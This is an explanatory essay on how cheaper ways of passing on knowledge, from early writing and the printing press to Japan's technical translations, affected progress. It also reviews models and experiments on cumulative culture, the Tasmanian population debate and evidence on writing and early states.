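# Historical effects of cheaper knowledge transmission on the pace of human progress

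## What does it mean for knowledge to become cheaper to pass on, and how can the effect be measured?

Knowledge transmission means people passing on what they know, whether by speech, demonstration, writing, print, post, telegraph or computer network. For most of history it was slow and expensive. Scribes copied books by hand, and a craftsman who wanted to learn a technique from another town usually had to go there and watch. Some inventions lowered the cost sharply. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) reports that the price of books in Europe fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, the first half-century of printing with movable type. Historians and economists have studied such inventions to find out how much faster a society progresses when passing on knowledge becomes much cheaper.

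"Progress" can mean more inventions, more people with a given skill, or faster economic growth, and one can happen without the others. Income per person in Britain and Sweden barely grew between the early 14th century and the start of the 18th, according to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), even though the printing press and Newton's laws of motion date from that period. In the modern case, knowledge can be passed on by weight copying, which exactly duplicates the numbers a neural network has learned in training. The copy has every skill of the original without any training of its own.

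### Five costs

Suppose a woman bakes a good rye bread and her cousin in another town wants to make it. First, someone has to write down the recipe, which is hard if the baker has never weighed the flour. Then someone has to copy it and carry the copy to the other town. The cousin has to know the recipe exists, find it, and judge whether it is any good. Finally, the cousin has to learn to bake the bread, and will make several bad loaves along the way.

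A photocopier removes almost all the work of copying a text, e-mail removes the work of carrying it, and a search engine removes much of the work of finding it. Someone learning to bake from the text will still make bad loaves. How much each invention matters depends on how much of the total work its step took. If the five steps take two hours, one, one, one and fifteen, instant copying saves one hour in twenty. It makes a much larger difference where a scribe needs months to copy a long book.

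Some steps in passing on knowledge also happen more often than others. An author writes a piece of knowledge down once, however many people read it. Every copy has to be made and transported, and every reader has to find the text and learn from it. Cheap copying can therefore help a text reach thousands of people without reducing the time each of them needs to study it.

Early printing lowered some costs of passing on knowledge more than others. Presses made books cheap to copy, but books were still expensive to transport because they were heavy and damp spoiled them. Dittmar cites contracts between printers in Lyon and Poitiers, about 360 kilometres apart, in which the allowance for transport raised the price of a book by 20 percent. According to one merchant family's records, insuring and shipping 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost the equivalent of 30 days' wages for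 a skilled craftsman. Printers often reprinted a text in the next city rather than send copies there. The craft of printing itself was even harder to pass on in writing. The first known published instructions for casting type date from 1540, nearly a century after Gutenberg began.

*Digital Economics* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2019) similarly divides the effects of digital technology into lower costs of search, replication, transportation, tracking and verification. The first three correspond to finding, copying and carrying knowledge. Tracking and verification mostly concern people and firms, for instance whether a buyer can trust an online seller. The list omits setting knowledge down and learning it, which is reasonable in a survey of digital markets, since digitizing a text makes it no easier to write or understand.

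### Access costs, and what instructions leave out

Economic historians usually call the reader's side of this burden access cost, an idea they owe largely to Joel Mokyr. In *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, Mokyr includes in it the money, time or effort spent finding out whether an answer to a question exists, locating it, acquiring it and checking that it is correct.

The relevant measure is the lowest cost at which someone who doesn't yet have the knowledge can acquire it, plus the cost of finding such a person, because anyone who needs the knowledge can go to an expert. An average over the whole population would be misleading. Mokyr's example is the Schrödinger equation, which most people could learn only at enormous cost but an advanced student of quantum mechanics can learn cheaply. If this combined cost rises high enough, society has in effect lost the knowledge,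 even if a copy survives.

Mokyr ranks the printing press among the most significant inventions for lowering access costs, but much of the reduction came from shared mathematical symbols, diagrams, faster mail, and the habit of publishing discoveries instead of guarding them. Postrel, in *When knowledge was spread around so was prosperity*, relays Mokyr's description of Diderot's *Encyclopédie* as one of the "search engines" of its day. It made knowledge easier to find without requiring a new way of copying it.

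All of this works best for codified knowledge, which someone has set down in words, figures or symbols so that others can learn it without meeting its author. Tacit knowledge is skill that its holder cannot fully put into words, and people usually learn it by practicing beside an expert. Most techniques require both. Mokyr points out that even a simple recipe assumes a cook who knows how much a cup is and when water is boiling. He uses the term competence for the ability to read, interpret and carry out instructions, including the tacit knowledge they omit. Competence differs from the knowledge needed to write the instructions, much as playing Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata differs from composing it.

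The line between codified and tacit knowledge is open to dispute. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to the notion of tacit knowledge and criticised how their colleagues used it. One reason for caution is that people leave knowledge unwritten for different reasons. Some skills are hard to describe. Others would be easy to describe, but nobody finds it worth the expense, or the holder wants to keep them secret, as early printers did with the alloy of lead, tin and antimony they used for type. Cheaper writing and copying may lead people to record what they had not bothered to write down, but they do little for skills that are hard to describe.

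Transmission fidelity is how much of a skill or text survives each time it is passed on. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, expect higher fidelity to support more innovation, but doubt that it can do so indefinitely on its own, partly because people would need ever more years to learn what earlier generations had preserved. Absorptive capacity is the literacy, training, vocabulary and equipment that a person or society needs in order to use knowledge it can reach. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, explain that translators in 19th-century Japan could not at first put Western technical works into Japanese because the language lacked words for the machines.

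### What scholars count

Nobody can observe knowledge passing from one person to another in 1550, so scholars count the traces it left. Five kinds are common.

- Books produced. The British Library's catalogue of the earliest printed books has 27,873 entries from before 1501. Such catalogues largely omit pamphlets, price lists and other cheap printed matter, which Dittmar considers a large part of what presses turned out. A count of editions also gives no idea of how many people read them.
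- Citations. These show that one author knew another's work and acknowledged it. They leave out whatever a mechanic read and used without writing anything. And a work that becomes easier to find may gain citations at the expense of an equally good one, with no gain in knowledge.
- Patents. A patent records an invention that somebody chose to disclose. Patent law excludes discoveries about nature, and many inventors preferred secrecy. Mokyr argues that falling access costs made secrets harder to keep and so increased the need for patents. If that is right, cheaper transmission could raise the number of patents even where the number of inventions stayed the same.
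- City population. Historians have no income figures for individual early modern cities, and wage data for only about twenty. Dittmar uses population instead. More people died than were born in the towns of the time, so a town grew only if it attracted migrants, and migrants generally came for wages and opportunities. But population also fell for reasons unconnected with knowledge (Leiden lost a third of its people after a Spanish siege), and one town's migrants are another place's loss.
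- Productivity, or output for a given amount of labour and other inputs. This comes closest to what economists mean by progress, and for early periods it is the hardest to measure. Juhász and colleagues have to infer the productivity of 19th-century industries from trade statistics. National totals can also hide a large change in a small trade such as bookselling, and, as the Nobel Prize account notes, growth includes things like new medicines and easier communication, which a sum of money reflects only in part.

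A study that finds more books or citations shows that knowledge spread, but it needs further evidence to show that people invented more or lived better as a result.

### Separating cause from coincidence

Printers set up shop where they expected customers. If cities with presses later did well, the press may have helped them, or the printers may have picked cities that were going to do well anyway. Many of the methods in this literature are meant to separate these two explanations.

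One way to measure the effect is to compare the change in affected places with the change in similar places that were not affected. Suppose a town grew by 10 percent in the century before it got a press and by 30 percent in the century after, while a similar town without a press grew by 10 percent and then by 15. Growth rose by 20 percentage points in the first town and by 5 in the second, so the estimated effect of the press is 15 points. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that growth in the first town would also have risen by 5 points without a press, which nobody can observe. A researcher can at least check whether the two towns grew alike beforehand. Dittmar did this and found that cities that adopted printing early had no significant growth advantage between 1400 and 1500.

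Such comparisons are most convincing when they use a natural experiment, an event that changed conditions for some people and not for similar others. Juhász and colleagues treat Japan after 1868 as a natural experiment. In 1870 Japanese readers had almost no technical books in their own language. The government then paid for many dictionaries and translations, and by 1890 only English and French had more technical books. Other poor countries saw nothing similar. But the Japanese government chose this policy while reforming much else, which weakens the comparison between countries. The researchers therefore also compare industries within Japan. They estimate how much each industry stood to gain from the new books by measuring how closely the wording of its technical manuals resembled that of British patents, then test whether the industries with most to gain exported more and became more productive.

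Another approach uses an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the cause under study. In the 1450s only a few men in Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, knew how to print with movable type. Their apprentices carried the craft outward, and cities near Mainz tended to get presses sooner. Dittmar uses distance to Mainz to predict which cities would adopt printing, then tests whether predicted adoption is associated with later growth. Because the prediction doesn't depend on any skill printers had at picking promising cities, that skill cannot explain the result.

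The method assumes that distance from Mainz affected city growth only through the press. If being near Mainz brought a city some other advantage after 1450, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting growth to the press. Dittmar found no significant relation between distance from Mainz and city growth in the century before 1500. This is evidence against a long-standing advantage, but it can't rule out a new one.

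Studies of this kind often give their results in log points, which are differences between natural logarithms. A city whose population rises by 0.19 log points has grown by a factor of e to the power 0.19, or about 21 percent. A rise of 0.58 log points is growth of about 79 percent, so for large increases the figure in log points is well below the percentage. Economists use log points because successive changes can be added together. A rise of 0.19 followed by a fall of 0.19 returns a city to its original population, whereas a rise of 21 percent followed by a fall of 21 percent leaves it about 4 percent smaller.

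None of these methods measures the total effect directly, because each compares some places or industries with others. If presses drew migrants away from towns without them, the comparison would show a large effect even if Europe as a whole gained little. If cheap books reached the towns without presses too, the comparison would understate the effect. To calculate what share of all city growth printing explains, Dittmar has to assume that presses did not hold back other cities.

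### A higher level or a faster rate

Even an accurately measured gain can be either a level effect or a growth-rate effect. A level effect is a one-time gain that leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, while a growth-rate effect is a lasting change in how fast knowledge or output grows. In *On the mechanics of economic development*, the economist Robert Lucas calls this distinction fundamental and complains that even sophisticated discussions of growth often blur it.

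Three hypothetical economies start with the same income and grow by 1 percent a year. The first continues at that rate. In the second, cheaper books raise income once, by 10 percent, and growth then continues at 1 percent. In the third, cheaper books permanently raise the growth rate to 1.1 percent. After 100 years the second and third economies are both about 10 percent richer than the first, and a historian with figures only for the start and end of that century could not tell whether cheaper books had raised income once or raised the growth rate. After 200 years the second is still 10 percent richer than the first, while the third is 22 percent richer. After 300 years the third is 35 percent richer than the first.

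Level effects that arrive slowly are easy to mistake for faster growth. Lucas describes a country that takes ten years to remove an inefficiency worth 5 percent of output. Its annual growth is half a percentage point higher for that decade, then returns to its earlier rate. Larger gains can take much longer to run out. In *Smith meet Jones*, Cochrane (2015) argues that China's long boom was purely a level effect, which came from removing barriers to efficiency and not from anything that raises long-run growth, such as more research.

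Cheaper transmission could plausibly produce either a one-time gain or permanently faster growth. When techniques already used in one town become available in every town, the others catch up and there is no further gain. But Mokyr also observes that invention often consists of recombining existing techniques, so cheaper access to them makes further invention more likely, and the new inventions can be recombined in turn. Whether that process can keep growth permanently higher depends on how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. A difference in city growth over a single century is compatible with either outcome, however well it is measured.

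## How much does the growth of skill depend on how well it is passed on?

A craft can improve from one generation to the next even if most pupils end up worse at it than their teachers, as long as a few end up better and the next generation learns from those few. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) expressed this idea in a short formula relating a skill's progress to how well people copy it and how many people try. The formula has become a starting point for research on cumulative culture, meaning knowledge built up over generations beyond what one person could work out alone.

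### Henrich's model

Suppose many people in a region make fishing nets, and each has a skill score. In every generation, learners find the best net-maker of the previous generation and try to copy that person. Copying is hard, so most of them fall short, typically by an amount *a*. Their results also vary because of luck, mistakes and experiments, so a few learners surpass their teacher by accident; *b* measures how much the results vary.

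Average skill rises if the teacher's lead over the average net-maker is larger than the average pupil's shortfall. Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. In a group of N people, the best is then ahead of the average by about *b* times ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average pupil ends up *a* − 0.577*b* below the teacher. This is less than *a* because the lucky few pull the average up, and the number 0.577 (Euler's constant) comes from the shape of the curve. Subtracting the shortfall from the lead gives the change in average skill per generation:

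change = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Skill holds steady when the change is zero. Solving for N gives the smallest population that can keep the skill:

smallest N = e^(a/b − 0.577)

If *a* is seven times *b*, it takes about 616 people to keep the average skill from falling. With 1,000 people, the average rises by about half of *b* per generation. With 300, it falls by about 0.7*b* per generation, and Henrich expects the decline to continue until people make a simpler kind of net that they can copy well enough.

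If better teaching halves *a* and leaves *b* unchanged, the skill needs only about 19 people. The difference is greater for harder skills, which have a larger *a* relative to *b*.

| a/b | People needed | People needed after halving a |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | 7 |
| 7 | 616 | 19 |
| 9 | 4,550 | 51 |

Better copying and a larger population are therefore substitutes, but the population must grow a great deal to match an improvement in copying. At *a*/*b* = 7, halving the loss adds as much to the change in skill per generation as multiplying the population by 33. Doubling the population adds only 0.69*b*, whatever its starting size.

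Cheaper transmission could change either *a* or N. Clear written instructions might lower *a*. Letting people in distant towns learn from the same expert raises N, the number of people who can learn from one another, which may be much larger than the population of a village or much smaller than that of a country.

The example assumes that *b* stays the same, but it might not. A manual that makes everybody copy more exactly could remove lucky improvements along with the mistakes. If it halved both *a* and *b*, the skill would still need 616 people, and each generation's gain or loss would be half as large. If copying were perfect and nobody experimented, both would be zero and skill would never change. Henrich counts people's own experiments as part of *b*, so a society that copied perfectly could still improve if some of its members kept experimenting after they had learned.

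### Keeping a whole stock of skills

Henrich's formula follows one skill at a time. In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated a society with many skills. The society starts with two of the ten simple skills that people could invent from nothing. At each step, it randomly invents another of the ten, combines two existing skills, modifies one, or loses one. Less useful skills are more likely to disappear. Each run lasts 5,000 steps.

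Lewis and Laland used the rate at which skills are lost to represent transmission fidelity, since a skill that people copy badly dies out sooner. They varied this rate from 20 to 70 percent of all steps. Skills built up only when losses made up half the steps or fewer, and their number and complexity rose sharply as losses fell from 50 to 40 percent. On its own, the loss rate explained 75 percent of the variation in an overall measure of how rich the culture became. The rate of combining skills explained 30 percent and the rate of modifying them 10 percent. Inventing skills from nothing had no significant effect.

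The threshold at one half follows largely from the model's setup. Nearly every step that isn't a loss adds a skill, so a society that loses skills in more than half of its steps must end up with fewer. Lewis and Laland also ran simulations in which the four rates varied independently, and these are better evidence that loss matters. The four strongest effects all involved the loss rate, alone or in combination with another rate. The ranking of the creative processes held up less well, because modifying skills mattered more than combining them in these simulations.

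Lewis and Laland note that no one had measured how faithfully people or animals copy. Other models put the threshold elsewhere. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, a 2018 simulation of how brains and social learning evolve together, learning from others took hold under a wide range of conditions only when fidelity was above 0.85, and it had to be close to 1 if nearly everyone started out learning alone. Models of this kind give good reason to think that fidelity matters and that its effect can be abrupt, but we can't use them to estimate how much a particular improvement, such as writing a technique down, helped.

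### Learning time as a ceiling

In Henrich's formula, a large enough population improves by the same amount every generation, forever. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, doubts this because each generation has more to learn than the one before. British students learn mathematical ideas in roughly the order in which people discovered them, from Babylonian arithmetic at ages five to seven to Newton's calculus at sixteen to eighteen. Even Master's students have only reached the mathematics of about 1900.

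Mesoudi therefore let the shortfall grow with the level of skill already reached. In the simplest case it is *a* times that level, and skill stops rising at the level where

a × level = b(0.577 + ln N)

Halving *a* doubles this ceiling. A society of 1,000 people that wanted to double it by growing instead would need about 1.8 million.

A second, more detailed model gives each person a fixed amount of effort to use over a lifetime. In one set of runs, each person had 1,000 units. Learning an existing idea took 5 units, and each attempt at a new one took 10, with about half of the attempts failing. People had to learn the ideas in order, so once the sequence reached about 200 ideas, learning it used up all their effort and left none for new ones. Adding people helped only up to a point. When learners could pick out the best version of each idea, a population of 100 did as well as any larger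 one, because its members already found nearly all the good ideas.

If learning an idea took half the effort, a person could learn roughly twice as many, but progress would stop again at the new limit. In the terms of the previous section, this is a level effect. Mesoudi also ran versions of his model in which learning and inventing became easier as knowledge grew, citing the printing press and the internet as inventions that make learning easier. In these versions, knowledge grew slowly, then quickly, and levelled out once the effort required reached a minimum he had set. He admits that this assumption has less empirical support, since the printing press was not derived from 15th-century mathematics.

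In these models, the effort of learning limits how far skill can grow, and cheaper books do little to reduce that effort. The ceiling on skill in Mesoudi's model therefore rises much less than the fall in book prices might suggest. Economists have looked for the same burden of learning among modern researchers, who now train for longer.

A 2025 model in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* also gives learners a budget. Newcomers to a social network start with a fixed amount of effort and spend some of it each time they copy a step from their most successful neighbour. In simulations from *High Selection Pressure Promotes Increase in Cumulative Adaptive Culture*, learning costs reduced what large or connected populations knew, but groups that interacted under very strong selection accumulated more knowledge with these costs than without them,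 which surprised the researchers.

### Experiments, and the trouble with copying the best

Psychologists have tried to reproduce cumulative culture in the laboratory. In a common design, one participant makes a paper aeroplane, a basket or a stone hand-axe, the next learns from it and makes another, and so on down a chain. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, the products are more likely to improve along the chain when participants can teach or talk, and in groups that are larger or only partly connected. Some experiments have found no advantage for larger groups. Products can improve even when participants don't understand why a design works, as long as they copy the successful ones.

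In *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), Derex and Boyd varied how much players of a computer game could see of each other's work. Some players saw exactly which resources others had combined to make an item, and could easily make it themselves. Others had to work out part of the combination. The quality of this information strongly affected how much the players accumulated. This is about as close as an experiment comes to changing *a* directly, though a list of ingredients on a screen is far easier to follow than a craftsman's hand movements.

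Their next experiment produced a result that one would not expect from Henrich's formula. For *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) recruited 144 students in Montpellier and put them in groups of six. Each player had 72 turns to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by choosing three ingredients at a time. The six starting ingredients allowed 56 combinations, two of which each unlocked a different new ingredient. One new ingredient opened path A and the other path B, and each path led to further ingredients. After the third step on each path, a player could progress only by combining what the two paths had produced.

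In twelve of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after every turn. Each of the other twelve groups was split into three pairs. Players in these groups saw only their partner's results for the first 36 turns, and after that one player at a time visited another pair for three turns.

| | Groups where all six shared results | Groups of three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third step on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
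| Reached the third step on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Reached both | 0% | 58.3% |

All seven groups that reached both then combined them and went further. If the two arrangements were equally good, a seven-to-nothing split would occur in fewer than one in a hundred experiments.

The fully connected groups did better at first. When somebody found a useful new ingredient, others took it up within two turns in almost 70 percent of cases, so the whole group soon took the same path. By then a player who switched to the other path would have scored less for a while, and few tried it. These groups found their best remedy after 35 turns on average, about halfway through the game. The pairs were slower, but some took path A and others path B, and the visitors brought the results together. But in three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had taken the same path.

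Derex and Boyd designed the game so that the best remedies required both paths. The experiment shows that too much contact can reduce variety and hold a group back, but it can't show how often real technologies depend on combining separate paths in this way. Derex and Boyd contrast their result with an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, in which well-connected groups did better at searching a map. Players in that experiment could jump between any two points, so a group that had settled on a poor spot could still leave it. Copying was also easy in the remedy game, whereas outside the laboratory small isolated groups lose skills, as in Henrich's model. Derex and Boyd therefore expect some intermediate amount of contact to work best. Derex, Perreault and Boyd later concluded in *Divide and conquer* (2018) that an intermediate level of population fragmentation works best.

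A related problem arises when everyone wants to work with the same experts. *Emergence of innovations in networked populations with reputation-driven interactions* (Gallarta-Sáenz, Pérez-Martínez and Gómez-Gardeñes, 2024) adapted the two-path game into a simulation of 1,000 people. They reached the final combination sooner when they mildly preferred partners with a high reputation than when they chose partners at random. But a very strong preference concentrated knowledge in a few people, reduced the variety of discoveries and left most of the population unskilled.

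These findings qualify the case for raising N by connecting more people. In Henrich's formula, *b* is fixed and skill can improve in only one direction. If everybody copies the same expert, the population may lose alternatives that would have been worth combining later. Real societies often keep their groups partly separate. The BaYaka, hunter-gatherers of the Congo, live in camps with occasional exchange between them. They use 32 medicinal plants, and according to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, no one person knew all of them.

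### Does the archaeological record support the effect of population size?

Henrich built his model to explain the loss of technology in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the 18th century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres away had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed fishing spears. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared altogether, while stone tools gradually improved.

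The formula can produce such a mixture. Henrich estimates N at 800 to 1,000, which is the number of adults of one sex in a population of about 4,000. A skill with *a*/*b* = 8 needs about 1,670 people, so it would decline. A skill with *a*/*b* = 6 needs only 227, so it would keep improving. But these ratios are illustrations. Henrich left it to experimental archaeologists to estimate *a* and *b* for real tools.

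A cold climate is not an obvious alternative explanation. Henrich points to the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar or harsher climate and hunted similar animals, yet had bows, seal nets, sewn clothing and bone-tipped arrows. They were at least twice as numerous and were in contact with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject this account in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They note that bone points are the only artefact archaeologists know the Tasmanians stopped making. People made them by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which were harder to make. If that is right, the loss doesn't fit a theory in which the most difficult skills disappear first. Many of the other missing tools may never have existed on the island.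 Henrich allowed for this and found their absence equally puzzling, but failing to develop a tool is weaker evidence of decline than losing one.

They also dispute the assumption that learners seek out the best practitioner. Ethnographers report that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where people copy only a parent, or only what most others do, population size has no effect on skill.

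In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply published later in 2016, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues argued that children learn first from their parents and later from anyone who does noticeably better, as when Aka foragers learn from great hunters. Henrich's original paper had included a version of its model in which learners copy the best practitioner only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise. In that version, the population needed for skill to grow stays the same, but skill changes only *p* times as fast.

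That version assumes that children lose no skill, on average, when they learn from their parents. Without this assumption, the argument mostly holds. The next outstanding practitioner can still come from the people who copied the last one, so if a share *p* of learners copy the best, the population needed is at most 1/*p* times as large. For the skill that needed 616 people, the upper limit is about 1,230 if half of all learners copy the best and 6,160 if a tenth do. The critics are right that population size would not matter if nobody copied the successful, but a modest amount of copying is enough to make it matter.

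The field evidence is less favourable to Henrich. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, such as the risk of food shortage or how often people moved. Only two supported an effect of population size, one covering 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania and the other 45 small food-producing societies. Even those two did not account for specialisation. A larger society can have full-time smiths and carpenters, who get better through practice however many people they can copy. In four of the other six studies, environmental risk was the only factor associated with more complex tools.

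Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies used census counts of peoples who were in close contact with their neighbours. The theory concerns the number of people who share information, which may be large even for a small band if it trades with twenty others. The objection is fair, and Henrich had made the distinction in 2004. But it makes the theory harder to test, because measuring who learned from whom is much harder than getting a census. For prehistoric peoples, Derex and Boyd suggest looking at how far raw materials travelled and at personal ornaments such as shell beads, which may have marked the boundaries between groups.

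## What did writing change, and how fast?

Before writing, knowledge lasted only as long as somebody remembered it and passed it on. *Social Scale and Collective Computation* (Kohler, Bird and Wolpert) describes how societies without writing supported memory with myths, rituals, art and features of the landscape. But information can be lost each time someone retells it or carries it as a spoken message. The paper cites an Athenian commander in Sicily who, according to Thucydides, sent an important report home as a letter so that the Athenians would know his opinion "without its being lost in transmission".

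Writing had its greatest effect on the first of the five steps in passing on knowledge, because people could set down what they knew. It also made knowledge easier to carry, since a messenger no longer had to memorise or even understand the message. In time, it made knowledge easier to find, too. Maiocchi (2019), in *Writing in Early Mesopotamia*, points out that indexes, catalogues and even simple indentation let a reader go straight to one passage, which a listener can't do with speech.

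Scribes had to copy every text by hand, so books remained scarce and expensive until printing. Readers also had to learn the script. Few people in Mesopotamia could read and even fewer could write, according to *Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024). Scribes trained for years, probably at the palace's expense. A society that kept many records eventually had to pay for schools, libraries and archives as well. At first, therefore, writing was worthwhile mainly for institutions with a lot to keep track of.

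### The first uses

In Mesopotamia, writing took nearly 5,000 years to develop from clay counting tokens. An essay quoted in languagehat's *the deep roots of writing* dates the earliest tokens to 8000 BCE. Much later, people began to seal tokens inside clay balls and press the tokens' shapes into the outside. They then replaced the balls with flat tablets that showed a number and a sign for the goods. Full writing, which could list people and combine several transactions in one document, appeared around 3300 BCE in Uruk, the largest city of the time.

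Between 3,000 and 5,000 of the earliest texts from Uruk survive, and nearly all are administrative. Scribes recorded grain, land, herds and labour, and calculated future debts. They sorted workers by sex and age with the same accounting methods they used for livestock. They also wrote lists of words. Merchants and others outside the elite took up writing only after 2000 BCE, more than 1,200 years after the earliest texts, and private archives then became common.

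According to a history quoted by Heller, writing began in Egypt in about 3400 or 3300 BCE, and local chiefs used it to control production and distribution. Egyptians also used early writing for ceremony and in royal tombs. The oldest surviving Chinese writing dates from about 1400 to 1200 BCE. At Anyang, scribes used animal bones and turtle shells to record the court's questions to an oracle, the predictions, and the outcomes. Discover's *What the Earliest Texts Say About the Invention of Writing* notes that this script already had about 4,000 standard characters, and that few people outside the royal circle would have seen the texts. Scholars therefore doubt that it was the first Chinese writing.

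The difference between these uses may partly reflect what people wrote on. Clay tablets are almost indestructible, while the bamboo and leaves used for everyday messages rot. If Chinese officials kept grain accounts on bamboo in 1300 BCE, the accounts would not have survived.

Historians also disagree about whether the needs of states led to the invention of writing. *Writing as bureaucracy vs. writing as magic* summarises the writer Michael Erard's case that states took over symbols which farmers already used for tallies and priests for prophecy. The tokens support this, since they are thousands of years older than any state. But tokens could only record quantities, and the step to full writing happened in the offices of Uruk's temples. Whether the state invented writing therefore depends largely on whether a temple that managed land and labour counts as a state.

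### How quickly a script can spread

Writing spread slowly in Mesopotamia in large part because of how difficult the script was and who controlled the training. A simpler script can spread much faster. Around 1821 Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who could not read English, finished a set of about 85 signs, each standing for a syllable of Cherokee. A Cherokee speaker who had learned the signs could read anything written in them. The Cherokee Nation adopted the script in 1825 and began publishing a newspaper in Cherokee and English in 1828.

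The Cherokee went from a finished script to a newspaper in seven years, which is very fast, but they had already seen their neighbours use writing, knew what it was good for, and could buy a printing press. We also can't tell from the newspaper what share of the Cherokee could read, particularly as its English columns were partly for outsiders. Still, the case shows that learning to write need not take years of training, as it did in Mesopotamia.

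### Size first, then records

If writing helped societies grow, large societies should be rare without it. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked for this pattern in Seshat, a database of past societies. They used 414 observations of 285 societies in 30 regions, from the Neolithic to just before industrialisation. Earlier researchers had combined 51 facts about each society into nine scores. Four measure size: population, territory, the capital's population, and the number of levels in the hierarchy. The others cover government, infrastructure, writing, texts and money.

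Nine scores are hard to compare at once, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which replaces them with a few combined scores. Suppose a doctor records the height, weight, arm length and shoe size of a thousand people. These measurements mostly rise together, so a single score for overall size captures most of the differences between people. A second score, uncorrelated with the first, might separate people who are heavy for their height from people who are thin.

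In the Seshat database, the first combined score gives similar weight to all nine measures and accounts for 77 percent of the variation. Small villages score low on it and empires score high. The second combined score accounts for 6 percent. It rises with writing, money and texts and falls with territory and population, so a society scores high if it has a lot of writing and money for its size.

Shin and colleagues found that as the first score rose, the average second score fell, rose and then fell again. Small societies mostly grew in size. Mid-sized societies added writing, texts and money faster than they added people or land, and the largest again grew mainly in size. The researchers call the first turning point the Scale Threshold and the second the Information Threshold. They interpret this to mean that a society must reach a certain size before better records are worth having, and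 later needs good records to grow much further.

According to Kohler and colleagues, the median population was about 23,000 among example societies near the first threshold and 87,000 among those near the second. The averages were far higher, at 48,000 and 300,000, so societies reached these points at very different sizes. Iceland was near the first threshold in the year 1000, when its people had a common law but would not write it down for more than a century.

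Shin and colleagues argue against dismissing a pattern in a score that explains only 6 percent of the variation, because such percentages can mislead. In their illustration, points lie exactly on a wave, yet a straight line through them accounts for 98 percent of the variation while missing the wave.

Their other cautions are more serious. They describe the thresholds as "elastic and porous", and say that the database is still quite small and that their main results come from inspecting graphs. They found two clusters of societies that looked like natural stages of development, but concluded that the clusters were probably an artefact of when each region's observations began. They also warn that the largest societies may look alike because many had reached the top of Seshat's scales. This could also help explain the final phase, because a society that already has every kind of text Seshat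 records can keep growing in population while its score for texts stays at the maximum.

Some of the underlying entries are also uncertain. In Seshat's *Kinds of Written Documents*, researchers marked an entry for Sierra Leone from 1650 to 1832 "absent" by inference. For Iceland, a specialist thought a date of 1000 was probably right if imported books count.

Even with perfect data, the pattern could not show that writing caused growth, because trade, better farming or war might have increased both. The order of events is also often unclear, because most observations are a century apart. Shin and colleagues give the example of Japan's Kansai region, which they place past the Information Threshold by the year 500, but they list the introduction of Chinese script among the changes that had occurred by 600. The ruling clan was extending its territory throughout both centuries, and script might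 have helped it to expand or become useful because of the expansion. The growth being measured is also in population and territory, and a state can double both by conquest without inventing anything.

### Did writing make states more capable?

Benati and colleagues tested the effect of writing more directly. They collected evidence on 32 Mesopotamian and western Iranian towns at 50-year intervals between 3450 and 2900 BCE. Some adopted full writing in that period and others never did, so the researchers could make a difference-in-differences comparison.

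Towns with writing had more and larger government buildings. They were also more likely to have images of priest-kings and of officials supervising work, which the researchers take as signs of a bureaucracy with several levels. Writing had no detectable effect on fortifications or metal weapons, which were associated with the earlier number tablets instead. The results were similar when the researchers related each outcome to whether the town had writing 50 years earlier.

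They define government buildings as large buildings with remains of administrative or collective activity. This is a problem because clay tablets are such remains, so archaeologists may find it easier to recognise a government building in a town that had writing.

Climate is another possible explanation. *Writing and the Early State*, an earlier summary of the project by Carugati and Benati, compared southern Mesopotamia, where full writing developed, with the north, where it didn't. A drier climate had turned southern marshes into good farmland while holding back northern towns that depended on rain. In the 2024 version, the effects remain after controlling for temperature and rainfall.

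But most of them disappear once Benati and colleagues account for who ruled each town. Writing spread from Uruk to towns run by religious elites, whatever their size or distance from Uruk. Among towns with the same kind of elite, those with writing did not have clearly more government buildings. Only the evidence from seals remained significant. The researchers suggest that temples adopted writing because they managed many people who were not relatives and needed formal records of who owed what, and that writing then strengthened the state.

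That is possible, but if temples had strengthened the state only through writing, towns with writing should have done better than other temple towns. Perhaps temples built large halls and hired officials for other reasons. Or perhaps writing and temple rule occurred together so often that 32 towns are too few to separate their effects. Benati and colleagues acknowledge that archaeological evidence doesn't allow a clean test of cause and effect.

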